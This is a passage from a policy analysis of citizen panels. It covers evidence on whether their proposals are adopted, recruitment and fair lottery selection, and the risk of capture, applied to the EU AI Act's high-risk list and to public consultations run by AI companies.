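*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2017) traced what happened to individual proposals from 39 local participation processes in 25 municipalities in the Spanish regions of Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid. The processes ran between 2007 and 2011, and the researchers followed up in 2014. They took at most 20 proposals from each process so that no single one would dominate, searched official records and the press, and held 162 interviews with officials, politicians and participants. They dropped proposals on which important informants contradicted each other, which left 571 of the original 611.

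Local authorities had fully carried out 35% of these proposals, changed or only partly carried out close to 31%, and rejected or abandoned a similar share. The success rate is about one-third or two-thirds, depending on whether the middle group counts as success. That group includes cases as different as a programme that started and then closed, and an activity that moved from weekdays to weekends.

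The team then estimated how features of a proposal, of the process and of the town affected the outcome. These are the estimated chances that an authority would carry out a proposal in full:

| Feature | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both governing politicians and the responsible officials supported the proposal | 46% | 17% |
| The proposal challenged existing policy or practice | 26% | 42% |
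| The proposal came from participatory budgeting, where residents share out a set sum | 51% | 30% |

Expensive proposals were about 20 percentage points more likely to fail than cheap ones, and outside funding reduced the risk of rejection by 15 points. The quality of the process also mattered. Authorities fully carried out 45% of proposals where organisers had used facilitators, good information and outside consultants. The town's size, wealth and experience with public participation made no significant difference.

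Most of these processes were something other than citizen panels, such as advisory councils, planning exercises and open workshops, often with self-selected participants. The percentages therefore do not carry over to panels chosen by lottery. The pattern probably does, because it comes from constraints on the authorities, such as a mayor's budget, which are the same whoever wrote the proposal. One weakness is that the team mostly relied on interviewees to judge, years later, whether a proposal had challenged existing practice, and an official may remember a project as uncontroversial because it went ahead.

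Font and colleagues suspect that their figures make the authorities look better than they should. Badly organised processes left no trace online, so the sample missed them, and many of the informants worked for the town hall. Most proposals were also modest, such as a walking trail or a plan for the old town centre. The finding about challenges to existing policy is the most relevant to AI classification, because a panel that wanted tenant screening on the high-risk list, for instance, would be asking the Commission to reverse itself.

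### Why a count overstates influence

Suppose that a panel makes 20 recommendations about Annex III and the Commission adopts 12, a success rate of 60%. If officials had already planned nine of the twelve, the panel changed three decisions, or 15% of what it asked for. The adoption rate measures how often the panel and the authority agree. They may agree because officials followed the panel, because the panel adopted ideas that officials presented to it, or because both responded to the same news.

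Font and colleagues interpret their results the same way. Authorities carried out some proposals they did not support, but they mostly chose cheap ones that matched what they already wanted. The researchers think many of these would have gone ahead without any public participation.

Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, reviewed how scholars study the effects of citizen panels on policy. They searched a database for publications on citizen panels, narrowed 1,455 results to 131 that dealt with these effects, and found three approaches. Researchers compared recommendations with later decisions (congruence, 105 publications), looked for signs that politicians, officials or journalists discussed the panel's work (consideration, 128), or examined whether the panel changed how an authority makes decisions (structural change, 16). Many publications used more than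 one approach.

Their main example of congruence without influence is a deliberative poll on Canadian energy policy. Later policy matched the participants' views, but a close study found that the policy came from bargaining among politicians and interest groups and that the poll played a very marginal part. Congruence can also be judged only when a panel makes a clear recommendation. Some panels produce only a list of values, and nobody can check whether a law has adopted a value such as fairness.

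A count can also miss influence. Citizens' juries in Canada considered xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs, tissues and cells into people. No policy followed, and decision-makers did not take up the recommendations. But researchers interviewed the people involved a decade later and found that health officials had learned how to work with citizen panels, had a higher opinion of them, and had created standard procedures for involving the public. The juries therefore succeeded only on the third measure, structural change. Few researchers follow up after ten years, which may be one reason only 16 of the 131 publications deal with it.

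### Tracing a decision back

Jacquet and Van der Does recommend process tracing, which starts from a decision and works backwards. The researcher sets out the steps by which the panel could have caused the decision, then lists the evidence each step would leave, such as a draft that changed after the panel reported, or minutes in which an official cites the panel's reasons. The researcher also looks for the evidence that rival explanations would leave. The Danish parliament's 1987 record allows a small version of this, since it shows that the committee had agreed on its clause about animals before anyone in the debate cited the panel.

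France's Convention asked for an end to domestic flights on routes that a train could cover in under four hours. The 2021 law set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected very few routes. In the Oeko-Institut's *EU citizen assemblies call for more sufficiency in climate action plans*, Carina Zell-Ziegler, one of Lage's co-authors, gives the ban as an example of a government taking up an assembly's recommendations. A count of adopted proposals would also score it as at least a partial success.

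The shorter limit came from the government's own earlier policy. In the spring of 2020, before the Convention delivered its report, the finance minister demanded that Air France cut domestic flights wherever a train took less than two and a half hours, as a condition of state aid during the pandemic. The Convention may still have mattered, because a condition on one airline became a law for all of them, and ministers who had promised to pass on the proposals would have found it awkward to drop this one. On this evidence, the Convention probably helped to extend an existing policy and put it into law, which is more believable than the claim that citizens banned short flights.

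The method takes weeks of work on a single decision and depends on records that governments may not release. It also rarely gives a number, so it cannot replace counts for comparing many panels. Researchers can sensibly count first and then trace the decisions that look most like successes, particularly those that went against the authority's earlier statements.

### What went with uptake

It seems almost necessary for a panel's sponsor to have the power to carry out its proposals. The UK committees could not carry out their assembly's proposals, whereas the French president could put a bill before parliament within months. But that power did not ensure faithful adoption in France, where the president could also remove three proposals in a day and ministries could weaken others while drafting. The sponsor's power must also cover the subject of the proposals. Lage and colleagues note that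 authorities in Scotland and Austria rejected some recommendations, saying that a higher level of government was responsible. A national panel on high-risk AI would get the same response, because only the EU can change Annex III.

In Ireland, having a body responsible for taking the report forward made a visible difference. Jacquet and Van der Does describe the opposite case, an Austrian consensus conference whose recommendations went to parliament. No debate or bill followed, the press took little interest, and nobody mentioned the conference after its closing ceremony. In Alberta, the media ignored a citizens' panel on energy and climate, but the city council and its staff studied the recommendations carefully when they discussed a new energy strategy, for which the panel's report was useful. This suggests that a report's timing in an official process matters more than publicity, though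 one city and one conference are thin evidence.

Some panels have also checked how officials used their advice. In Dakota County in the United States, 24 citizens advised on a land-use plan and then met again to vote on whether officials had interpreted their recommendations correctly. The French Convention's marks served a similar purpose on a national scale, but the Dakota jurors could comment while officials were still working on the plan.

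The evidence on narrow questions is mixed. Ireland's 13 recommendations were easier for a committee to work through than France's 149. A government with 149 proposals can also choose the convenient ones and still announce a long list. In the Spanish data, the number of proposals did not significantly affect the chance of adoption across all processes, but it did when Font and colleagues left out participatory budgeting. The drawback of a narrow question is that an authority can raise its adoption rate by asking only about things it already plans to do. Finland's panel of 33 citizens commented on measures that the environment ministry had already chosen for its climate plan, so whatever they supported was likely to go ahead.

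Evidence for a duty to respond comes mostly from good examples. In 2014 Melbourne's city council asked 43 randomly selected people to advise on its ten-year, A$5 billion financial plan. The council considered their report for seven months and accepted 10 of the 11 recommendations. It printed the recommendations in the citizens' own words in an annex, with its reasons for each decision. The council might have accepted as many without the annex, but the annex let anyone check how it had responded.

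Where authorities have no such duty, a reply can have almost no substance. In the OECD data, 42% of authorities published a response without meeting the participants, and only 24% told participants about it directly. Some governments that hold open consultations on AI have done worse. *Lost in Translation* (2025) reports that Colombia credited citizens with improving its AI roadmap, but published the final text six days after comments closed, with the structure and content of the draft unchanged. *Lost in Translation* also gives a better example from Australia, where the government answered suggestions from named companies and even from an anonymous individual.

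An authority's response to a panel is most informative if the authority stated its position before the panel met, because researchers can then see whether the position changed. The Commission did this, perhaps unintentionally, for several disputed AI uses in its first yearly review of Annex III. If a panel considered those uses next year and the Commission then listed one of them, researchers would know the Commission's earlier position and could look in its file for what changed it.

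## Who is invited and who takes part

Whether a panel can represent the public depends on who remains after the invitations, the lottery and the dropouts. Organisers can correct some of the distortions these steps introduce, but not all.

### From 30,000 letters to 103 people

Climate Assembly UK, which advised House of Commons committees on net zero in 2020, published figures for each step of its recruitment.

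| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Letters posted from 6 November 2019 | 30,000 |
| Positive replies | 1,748 (5.8%) |
| Selected by computer | 110 |
| Present at the first weekend | 108 |
| Present at the last weekend | 103 |

Parliament sent 80% of the letters to random addresses across the country and 20% to random addresses in the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. Residents of those addresses could volunteer if they were 16 or over and had stayed, or intended to stay, in the UK for at least a year, unless they were politicians or paid party employees.

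Volunteers gave their age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, whether they lived in a town or the countryside, and how concerned they were about climate change. A computer chose 105 people to match the population on these seven traits, plus five more from groups that were very small or likely to drop out. When someone withdrew before the first weekend, the organisers looked for a close match among the other volunteers.

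The members of Climate Assembly UK resembled the population on most traits. People with few or no qualifications made up 36.1% of members and 36.3% of the public. The match on climate views was looser. People who were "not very concerned" held 16 seats, about six more than their share, while those "not at all concerned" held three, two or three fewer than theirs. Elstub, Farrell and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Climate Assembly UK*, judged the members broadly representative and found that the older, more educated white men who usually take part in politics did not dominate.

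A reply rate of 5.8% is normal. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) found a median of 4% in the 343 cases for which the OECD's database gives a usable figure. The rates are hard to compare because organisers count replies differently. For the UK's 2017 assembly on Brexit, recruiters contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 were interested in principle and 1,155 agreed to enter the pool, so the rate was 55% or 23% depending on which group is counted.

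Some panels also lose many people after the draw. Germann (2025), in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, reports that only 63% of those selected for British Columbia's assembly took part, and 52% of those selected for the Dutch Civic Forum. Few members left Climate Assembly UK, probably in part because it paid them £150 a weekend and covered travel and childcare.

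### What chance does to a small panel

Even if everyone accepted their invitation, a small panel could differ from the public by chance. Suppose organisers pick n people at random and the public is evenly split on a yes/no question. In about 95% of draws, the panel's "yes" share will fall within 1.96 × √(0.25 / n) of the public's. The chance that a group making up 2% of the population has no one on the panel is 0.98ⁿ.

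| Members | Margin on a near-even vote | Chance that a 2% group is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 points | 72% |
| 60 | 13 points | 30% |
| 100 | 10 points | 13% |
| 150 | 8 points | 5% |

If a panel of 60 favours listing a use as high risk by 33 to 27, most of the public could easily be against it. In a panel of 16, the size of a consensus conference, even an 11 to 5 split could come from an evenly divided public. A panel of 100 has a 27% chance of including exactly one member of a group that makes up 2% of the public, and that person would have to speak for the whole group.

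These figures describe members' views before any discussion. They also assume a perfect random sample, so real panels can be further off.

### Quotas and unequal chances

Organisers set quotas to prevent gaps in representation. For example, a panel of 40 might have to include between 19 and 21 women. Because graduates volunteer more often, non-graduates are usually underrepresented among volunteers, so each of them needs a higher chance of selection to fill the quota. Quotas therefore conflict with the idea that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance.

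Quotas still leave room for choice in how a panel is drawn. Suppose twelve people volunteer for a panel of two: eight women with degrees, one woman without a degree, one man with a degree and two men without. The quotas require one woman and one man, and one graduate and one non-graduate. The panel can be any of 16 pairs of a woman with a degree and a man without one, or the single pair of a woman without a degree and a man with one. Without quotas, a lottery would give each volunteer a 17% chance of selection, but with them somebody must decide how often to draw each kind of pair.

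*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) examined how organisers had been choosing panel members from volunteers. The Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits panels, had used an algorithm that added members one by one and avoided choices likely to break a quota later. It found panels that met the quotas but did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. In nine of the ten real pools tested, some volunteers had almost no chance, and these tended to be people with several traits that were common among volunteers. To make up for this, such people would have had to accept invitations at about 100 times the average rate, which is impossible when the average is 2% to 5%.

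The replacement, called LEXIMIN, makes the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. It starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and calculates the fairest probabilities for drawing them. It then adds whichever permitted panel would improve fairness most and recalculates, until no further panel would help. It draws one panel using the final probabilities. In a pool of 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, about the size of Climate Assembly UK's, equal chances would have given each person 6.4%. The lowest chance was at most 0.03% under the old algorithm and 2.6% under LEXIMIN.

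Computer scientists have since proposed other rules. *Minimax*, described in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), makes the highest chance as low as possible. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes making the draw as random as the quotas allow, which means that every permitted panel is equally likely. In the example of twelve volunteers, the rules give these chances:

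| Rule | Each woman with a degree | Each man without a degree | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEXIMIN | 11% | 44% | 11% |
| Minimax | 8% | 33% | 33% |
| Every permitted panel equally likely | 12% | 47% | 6% |

None of these results is the only fair one, because LEXIMIN protects the volunteers with the worst chances while Minimax reduces the reward for lying. Volunteers describe themselves, and Spada and Peixoto warn that someone who knows the quotas could claim a rare combination of traits to improve their odds. A campaigner or software salesperson who wanted a seat on an AI panel would have a reason to lie, and nobody could check what they said about their attitudes to AI.

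Organisers can at least make the draw visible. For a panel in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped turn LEXIMIN's result into a list of 1,000 panels, and the organisers used lottery machines to draw a three-digit number that selected one of them. Each volunteer could see how many of the 1,000 panels included them.

An EU-wide panel would also need to choose which cities' residents to invite before sending any letters. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) studies how to make this choice, using data from Germany's assembly on nutrition. Poor choices could leave out whole types of place, and the later draw could not correct this.

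### What quotas cannot correct

Quotas correct only for traits that organisers measure. Suppose one person in five follows AI news closely, and 12% of them accept an invitation, compared with 4% of everyone else. The overall acceptance rate would be 5.6%, close to Climate Assembly UK's, but 43% of the volunteers would follow AI closely. Quotas on age and education would remove this bias only if interest in AI depended on age and education. Inviting more people or seating more members would not remove it.

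Some people refuse invitations to citizen panels because they concentrate on their private lives, dislike public meetings or cannot make the dates, according to research by Vincent Jacquet that Spada and Peixoto cite. Others doubt their own political ability, feel alienated from politics or expect the panel to have no effect. A person who has given up on public authorities after a wrongful benefits decision may well be in the last group, and would be a valuable member of a panel on AI.

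Asking about attitudes helps, and Elstub and colleagues recommend that more assemblies set quotas on views of the topic, as the climate assembly did. They also advise organisers to reveal as little as possible about the topic during recruitment, so that volunteers are not mainly people already interested in it. An invitation to discuss "a question of national importance" would attract fewer AI enthusiasts and activists than one naming the AI Act. The two recommendations conflict, because a question about AI on the reply form reveals the topic unless organisers hide it among several others. Attitudes can also change after the draw. In the climate assembly, the share of members concerned about climate change rose between the recruitment survey and the first meeting.

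Quotas on single traits can also miss combinations of traits. A panel with enough women and enough young people may still have too few young women, as *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out. Flanigan and colleagues later found that the old algorithm and LEXIMIN represented such two-trait groups about equally well in the one pool they checked.

Covering every combination of traits takes far more people than panels have. Spada and Peixoto imagine four traits with five equal groups each, plus gender. That makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so the panel needs at least 1,250 members. If one of the five-group traits is replaced by a trait with a 10% minority, the minimum doubles to 2,500.

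### Should panels claim to be representative?

Spada and Peixoto conclude that organisers should stop justifying panels by their representativeness. Besides small samples, refusals and incomplete lists, they cite the way members influence each other. Once members talk, their opinions are no longer independent, and one persuasive speaker may sway the whole panel. A single panel, however large, therefore gives only one of the results the process could have produced. To estimate what an informed public would think, organisers would have to run several independent panels and average the results, which is difficult when each panel writes its own proposals.

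Kyle Redman, who designs and runs panels, answered an earlier version of the argument in Redman, Spada and Peixoto's *How representative is it really?*. Redman's panels require 80% support for a proposal, so sampling error is unlikely to turn a minority view into a recommendation. Redman also suggests paying participants more, such as A$3,000 for eight weekend meetings, and calls panels "broadly representative" without claiming they are statistically representative.

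The 80% rule addresses sampling error but not the absence of relevant people from the panel. If nobody on the panel has been through an automated visa check, 90% of members may agree because they never heard the argument that would have changed their minds. Spada and Peixoto add that a high threshold favours the status quo. If 70% of a panel voted to add tenant screening to Annex III, the panel would make no recommendation, and the Commission's decision to monitor would stand. Organisers could avoid this by publishing every vote, including those below the threshold.

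Better pay may lead more people to accept invitations, though Spada and Peixoto note that nobody knows what new biases large payments might bring. They also doubt that random invitations always work better than open ones. The only comparison they know of with similar methods on both sides found little difference in inclusiveness. That single study does not outweigh the repeated finding that open calls attract the same kinds of people.

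Their own proposals are more useful for AI. One justifies panels as protection against domination by organised groups. When the White House invited questions for President Obama online, over 92,000 people took part, and seven of the ten most popular questions on the budget were about legalising marijuana, after a campaign by a lobby group. A lottery makes this difficult because few members of any campaign will be invited. The Commission's 2025 consultation on high-risk AI, in which companies far outnumbered consumer organisations, had no such protection. This argument depends only on a fair draw and few organised interests in the room, so it supports a panel that checks the list of high-risk uses much better than one that decides it.

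Claims about representativeness also affect whether the public accepts a panel. Germann asked 1,308 Irish residents to judge a hypothetical parliamentary decision on basic income that always went against their own view. They rated the process as much fairer, by about 0.6 standard deviations, when a representative panel had advised parliament first. This gain fell by roughly half if either graduates or people who disagreed with the respondent were overrepresented by five percentage points. It disappeared if people who disagreed were overrepresented by 20 points. Germann told respondents the exact size of the bias, which voters rarely learn, so bias probably has a smaller effect in real politics. In a dispute over AI rules, however, companies or campaigners who disliked the outcome would have good reason to publicise the figure.

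### The people listed AI uses affect most

The people with the most at stake in the high-risk list are often the hardest to recruit.

| Group | Obstacle to recruitment |
|---|---|
| Migrants and asylum seekers | Official lists may omit them, and visa applicants abroad are on none |
| Benefit claimants | The fee for taking part may reduce their benefits |
| Job applicants | The group changes constantly, so no register lists them |
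| Criminal suspects | Few would identify themselves, and no census gives their share of the population |

The obstacles in the table need different remedies. Letters to random addresses can reach a foreign tenant who is not on the electoral register, but they miss people without a home. Climate Assembly UK advised members on benefits to check whether the fee would affect their payments, and offered them shopping vouchers as an alternative. A government could solve the problem properly by exempting the fee from benefit rules. Job applicants need less special treatment, because most adults have applied for a job and any panel will include several who have.

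A lottery alone will often leave out very small groups. A group making up 0.5% of the population would be missing from a random panel of 100 about 61% of the time. Organisers can oversample such a group by giving it more seats than its share of the population, but this changes the vote as well as the discussion. Raising a 2% group from two seats to ten could move the result by up to eight percentage points, so organisers should publish the votes of oversampled members separately, provided this does not identify anyone.

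Reserved seats go further, because they are justified by a specific failure to include a group instead of a general claim to mirror the public. In Vancouver, an earlier planning process had failed to recruit renters, so the Grandview-Woodland assembly of 2014 reserved places for them. The Commission's consultation provides similar grounds for reserving places for benefit claimants or migrants on an AI panel. But a seat doesn't guarantee influence. In *Engaging Marginalised Groups in Citizens’ Assemblies*, a study of the Brussels climate assembly and the Paris citizens' assembly, Gheyselinck, Junius and Caluwaerts note that assemblies often fail to counteract the inequalities that keep people from taking part on equal terms.

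A separate panel, or enclave, lets members of an affected group work out their views among themselves. EU-CIEMBLY, an EU-funded research project on exclusion from assemblies, planned an online enclave for November 2026 with people across Europe who are deeply affected by housing insecurity. According to Lopes's *EU-CIEMBLY Project*, it follows a pilot in Colchester, England, where local communities helped design the assembly, and one in Cyprus, which tested recruitment that accounts for overlapping disadvantages.

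The project's policy brief, summarised in CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026), makes eight recommendations. It calls for childcare, transport and digital training throughout a process, EU-wide standards for inclusion, and changes to the EU's own Citizens' Panels. Its advice on support and facilitation could apply directly to a panel on AI. The brief appeared before the enclave was due to meet, so it cannot show how well that design works.

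For AI, an enclave would suit people flagged by police software, who may not want to discuss the experience in front of strangers. Organisers would probably have to find them through defence lawyers and support groups, which would bring back some of the selection that a lottery is meant to avoid. The enclave's report could still go to a mixed panel as evidence, and that panel could question the enclave's members or their representatives before voting on the police uses in Annex III.

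## Who controls the question, the witnesses and the budget

Someone who controls a panel's question and evidence can determine its conclusion, even if the panel matches the population perfectly. Capture is open or hidden control of a process by an interested party, such as a sponsor, company, ministry or campaign. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?*, a study of a permanent citizen panel in Belgium, defines it more narrowly, as a powerful group deliberately steering public policy at the public's expense. On that definition, a panel that agrees with industry is captured only if somebody intended that result and the public loses by it. Intent is hard to prove, so most of the evidence shows where an interested party could interfere, and only some of it shows that one did.

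### From the choice of topic to the follow-up

The best-documented examples come from two panels on EU technology policy. In 2023 the European Commission brought together 150 people from across the EU to discuss virtual worlds (immersive online environments such as the "metaverse"). In 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the Council, convened 60 Belgians to discuss AI. Petit and Oleart observed every session of both panels and report on them in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026).

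Capture can begin with the choice of topic. The Commission's topics depended on which policies were under way and which departments were willing to take part. Missions Publiques, the consultancy that later organised both panels, had lobbied the Commission's communication department for a panel on technology before the Commission settled on virtual worlds. The firm may only have wanted the work, but its lobbying shows that outsiders can influence which subjects citizens discuss.

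The wording of the question can rule out some answers. The Commission asked what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds", which left no room to ask whether the EU should support them at all. A panel on tenant screening would face the same limit if it were asked "What safeguards should this software have?", because a proposal to ban the software would be off the subject.

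Briefing material shapes what members think the topic is about. In the information kit on virtual worlds, the first benefit listed was trying on clothes while shopping online, ahead of uses in medicine and education. The organisers later played a three-minute promotional film by the carmaker Renault without pointing out its bias or showing a critical view. The Belgian organisers avoided an initial briefing and instead circulated a list of books, films and television series. The list included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division, as well as the dystopian series *Black Mirror*.

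The choice of witnesses gives organisers even more influence. The Belgian panel heard from more than 40 experts, mostly from research, consulting and business, but none from trade unions or critical digital-rights groups. When members seemed too negative about AI in the early sessions, the organisers changed the experts for the last session to "re-balance" their views. Organisers should correct a one-sided list, but they should judge its balance by the range of views on it rather than by members' opinions after hearing the experts.

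Facilitators decide who speaks and for how long. During a discussion of AI in defence, one Belgian member said that speakers kept mentioning the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians. A moderator interrupted the member and called on somebody else. The expert later briefly acknowledged the Israeli case. One interruption proves little, since moderators also have to keep to time, but people who read only the final report would not know about it.

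Help with drafting is harder to assess. Legal experts who helped the French climate convention write its proposals could have influenced the content, but their involvement doesn't show that they did. The clearest example of drafters working unchecked is a company's consultation. In 2025, OpenAI turned about 1,000 people's rankings of chatbot answers into proposed rules without asking them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

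Finally, an authority can follow up selectively on a panel's recommendations. The Commission published its strategy on virtual worlds in July 2023, three months after the panel ended. It acknowledged the panel but mostly kept the citizens' input separate from its own text, and cited particular recommendations where they supported its argument.

Petit and Oleart call this citizenwashing, the use of citizens to make existing policy look as if it has public backing. Their evidence is stronger on what the organisers did than on how it affected the recommendations. More than a quarter of the 23 recommendations on virtual worlds dealt with research, innovation and the labour market, and only one mentioned penalties for companies. But no second panel was asked a differently worded question, so the members might have wanted investment anyway. The evidence of corporate influence is also indirect,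 resting mainly on research into how technology companies lobbied on EU digital laws that the panels' conclusions later agreed with. The account doesn't show any company instructing either panel's organisers.

### How much witnesses sway a panel

Three citizens' juries on onshore wind farms, held in Scotland in 2013 and 2014, show how witnesses are chosen in practice. The 47 jurors met in three towns, one with a wind farm nearby, one with a proposed wind farm and one with neither. Each jury heard five witnesses: two for wind farms, two against and one who was supposed to be neutral. A board overseeing the project chose the candidates. The organisers had to approach 25 people to find seven witnesses for the three juries. None of the seven was a woman, and one was a member of the board.

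Researchers interviewed all seven witnesses about six months later and five of them again the following year. The witnesses considered their own evidence sound and their opponents' evidence poor. Several doubted that jurors could follow the material, and some thought their job was to teach the jurors. But the jurors challenged what they heard, and their questions dealt mostly with facts. Jurors and other witnesses questioned whether the neutral witness was neutral.

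Interviews with seven people show that a witness list can become lopsided without anyone intending it, because it depends on who is free on a Saturday. On an AI panel, a software company could send an employee on full pay, while a tenant rejected by the company's product might lose a day's wages to attend. The interviews cannot measure how far the witnesses changed the jurors' minds.

An experiment in Finland tested the influence of witnesses more directly. Over one weekend in March 2021, 70 people met online to discuss the government's COVID-19 restrictions. The researchers split them into two groups of 35. One group questioned a legal scholar and a sociologist on the first day and two health experts on the second. The other group heard the same experts in the opposite order. Everyone answered surveys before the event and after each day.

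The researchers expected health experts to make people favour restrictions, legal and social experts to make them more critical, and whoever spoke first to have the greater effect. They found no consistent support for any of these predictions. After the first day, the group that had heard only the health experts moved towards binding rules in place of recommendations, but that shift disappeared once they had heard the legal and social experts. Support for restrictions rose slightly in both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

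The result is reassuring about the order of witnesses but is much weaker evidence about their selection, because both groups eventually heard both sides. If the event had ended on Saturday, the group that heard the health experts first would have reported a view that it gave up on Sunday. Leaving out half the witnesses may therefore matter more than the order in which they appear. The experiment was also small. Initial scores varied widely on the support scale of 0 to 50, so a simple comparison of two groups of 35 would reliably detect only a gap of at least about eight points. The surveys also allowed a comparison of each person's answers over time, which is more sensitive but could still miss a modest effect.

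Newig reviewed 92 empirical studies in *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* and also found substantial evidence that experts influence what panels recommend. Some influence is intended, but it is most likely to become undue when time is short, the subject is highly technical, or organisers choose the experts without openness or variety. Members judged expert knowledge more independently when they had longer to deliberate and heard competing experts. Classifying AI uses is a technical subject, so a jury that met for only a weekend or two would be at greater risk of undue influence.

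### Who pays

Funding a panel gives a sponsor influence even if the sponsor never issues an instruction. Facilitators are often private consultants, who have a reason not to embarrass a client if they hope for another contract. In the EU there are few clients. Besides its own panels, the Commission has funded at least nine projects on deliberative democracy launched between 2023 and 2025, putting in more than €25.83 million through its research programme, according to Petit and Oleart. These projects produce useful research, but much of the field now depends on money from the Commission, whose decisions an AI panel might criticise.

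A sponsor can also stop paying, as the Danish government did when it abolished the Board of Technology. The Belgian parliament that funds the permanent panel sets the total budget, while a council of former panel members decides how many panels to hold and how long they last. Parliament could still underfund the panel, but it cannot cancel one meeting because it dislikes the topic.

### Consultations run by AI companies

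When an AI company consults the public about its own products, it usually sets the question, pays for the event and decides what to do with the answers. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy, according to *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024), but few of these were citizen panels in the full sense.

In 2023, OpenAI offered grants, called "Democratic Inputs to AI", for outside teams to test ways of consulting the public. Its call for applications described such efforts as "complements rather than substitutes" for government regulation, as Democracy Technologies' *Open AI’s grant for deliberative processes* reports. OpenAI set the terms of the grants, and funding a method did not commit it to accept any team's result.

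Anthropic went further by letting the public propose rules instead of only reacting to them. For "Collective Constitutional AI", the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, asked 1,000 people to draft a "constitution" of principles for AI, according to Tech Policy Press. Anthropic still decided whether its products would follow the rules.

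Meta announced a "Community Forum" in June 2023 with the aim of "bringing people together to inform decision-making on generative AI", Democracy Technologies reported. It ran the forum as a deliberative poll with Stanford University and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, and 1,545 people took part, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. A company can keep a promise to "inform" decisions by reading the results and changing nothing.

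In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere joined Stanford in a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users, with 503 participants in India and the United States. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* described the topics beforehand as questions the industry was already considering. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, reports the participants' views but names no product or policy that any of the six companies changed as a result. One of the two guiding questions was where users see the most value in agents. That is a sensible question for a company, but it leaves out people who never chose the product, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's agent, and much of Annex III exists to protect such people.

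OpenAI has published the fullest account of what it did with the public's answers. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choice. OpenAI chose the prompts and produced the answers. The participants did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and OpenAI found that the two rankings agreed about 80% of the time.

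That figure is less independent than it looks, because OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. Where people and the model disagreed, staff and software drafted possible changes to the Spec. OpenAI then reviewed these internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The company acknowledged these limits and raised doubts about whether a largely automated process would be legitimate. Participants worked alone, without discussing the trade-offs, so the exercise resembled a detailed survey more than a citizen panel. It did lead OpenAI to commit to specific changes, which is more than Meta reported for the forum on agents. OpenAI said in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that it was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

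The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used findings from the Project's international public dialogues to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. This is the organiser's own account, and planning an evaluation falls well short of changing a rule. The Project also worked with Anthropic on the constitution and advised the industry forum, so it has an interest in companies finding public input useful.

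The Stanford method does not need a company to supply the agenda. In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on proposals taken from Colorado's law on automated decisions, with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). Participants discussed what the law should require of companies, which is much closer to setting a risk tier than deciding how an agent should treat its user.

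### Lobbying a panel and lobbying everyone else

Capture also threatens the bodies that would classify AI uses if panels did not.

| Process | How a company gains influence | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Law-making | Repeated meetings with politicians and officials | Votes, amendments and some records of meetings |
| Technical standards | Employees who sit on the committees that write them | The finished standard, but little of the bargaining |
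| Stakeholder consultation | More replies, and better-prepared ones | How many responded, and of what type |
| Citizen panel | The question, the briefing or the witness list | Whatever the organisers publish |

Petit and Oleart cite research that found large technology companies were heavily involved in drafting the AI Act. Standards bodies help determine how demanding the high-risk duties are in practice, though they do not decide which uses are high risk. Few tenants' groups can spare someone for years of their technical meetings. In the Commission's 2025 consultation, companies outnumbered consumer organisations by thirty to one. A panel therefore has to be compared with processes in which organised interests already have a strong position.

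Supporters argue that a panel chosen by lottery and soon dissolved is harder to lobby. Its members need no campaign money and have no political career to protect, and nobody knows who they are until shortly before they meet. They have roughly equal power, so a lobbyist has no party leader or minister to concentrate on. If a panel of 100 would vote 60 to 40 to list a use as high risk, a company would have to change eleven minds to reverse the result.

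But it might need to persuade only one organiser to drop a witness. The argument applies to members but not to staff, who are few, often stay from one panel to the next and decide what members see. Short service also has a drawback. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?* cites research finding that tighter term limits in the lower chambers of US state legislatures shifted power from legislators to interest groups. Legislators differ from panel members, but newcomers to either role depend on others for information.

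This literature contains no well-documented case of a company bribing panel members. That is only weak evidence that panels resist bribery, because most panels only advise and companies have little reason to spend money on them. Elstub and Khoban relay the philosopher Jason Brennan's concern that panels with real authority would come under pressure from parties and interest groups. Panels' resistance would be seriously tested for the first time if their votes could put a product on the high-risk list, with all the duties that follow.

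### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The permanent panel in Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, has one of the most elaborate defences against capture. Parliament set it up in 2019 and divided its work among three bodies:

- Citizens' assemblies of 25 to 50 people, chosen by lottery, write the recommendations.
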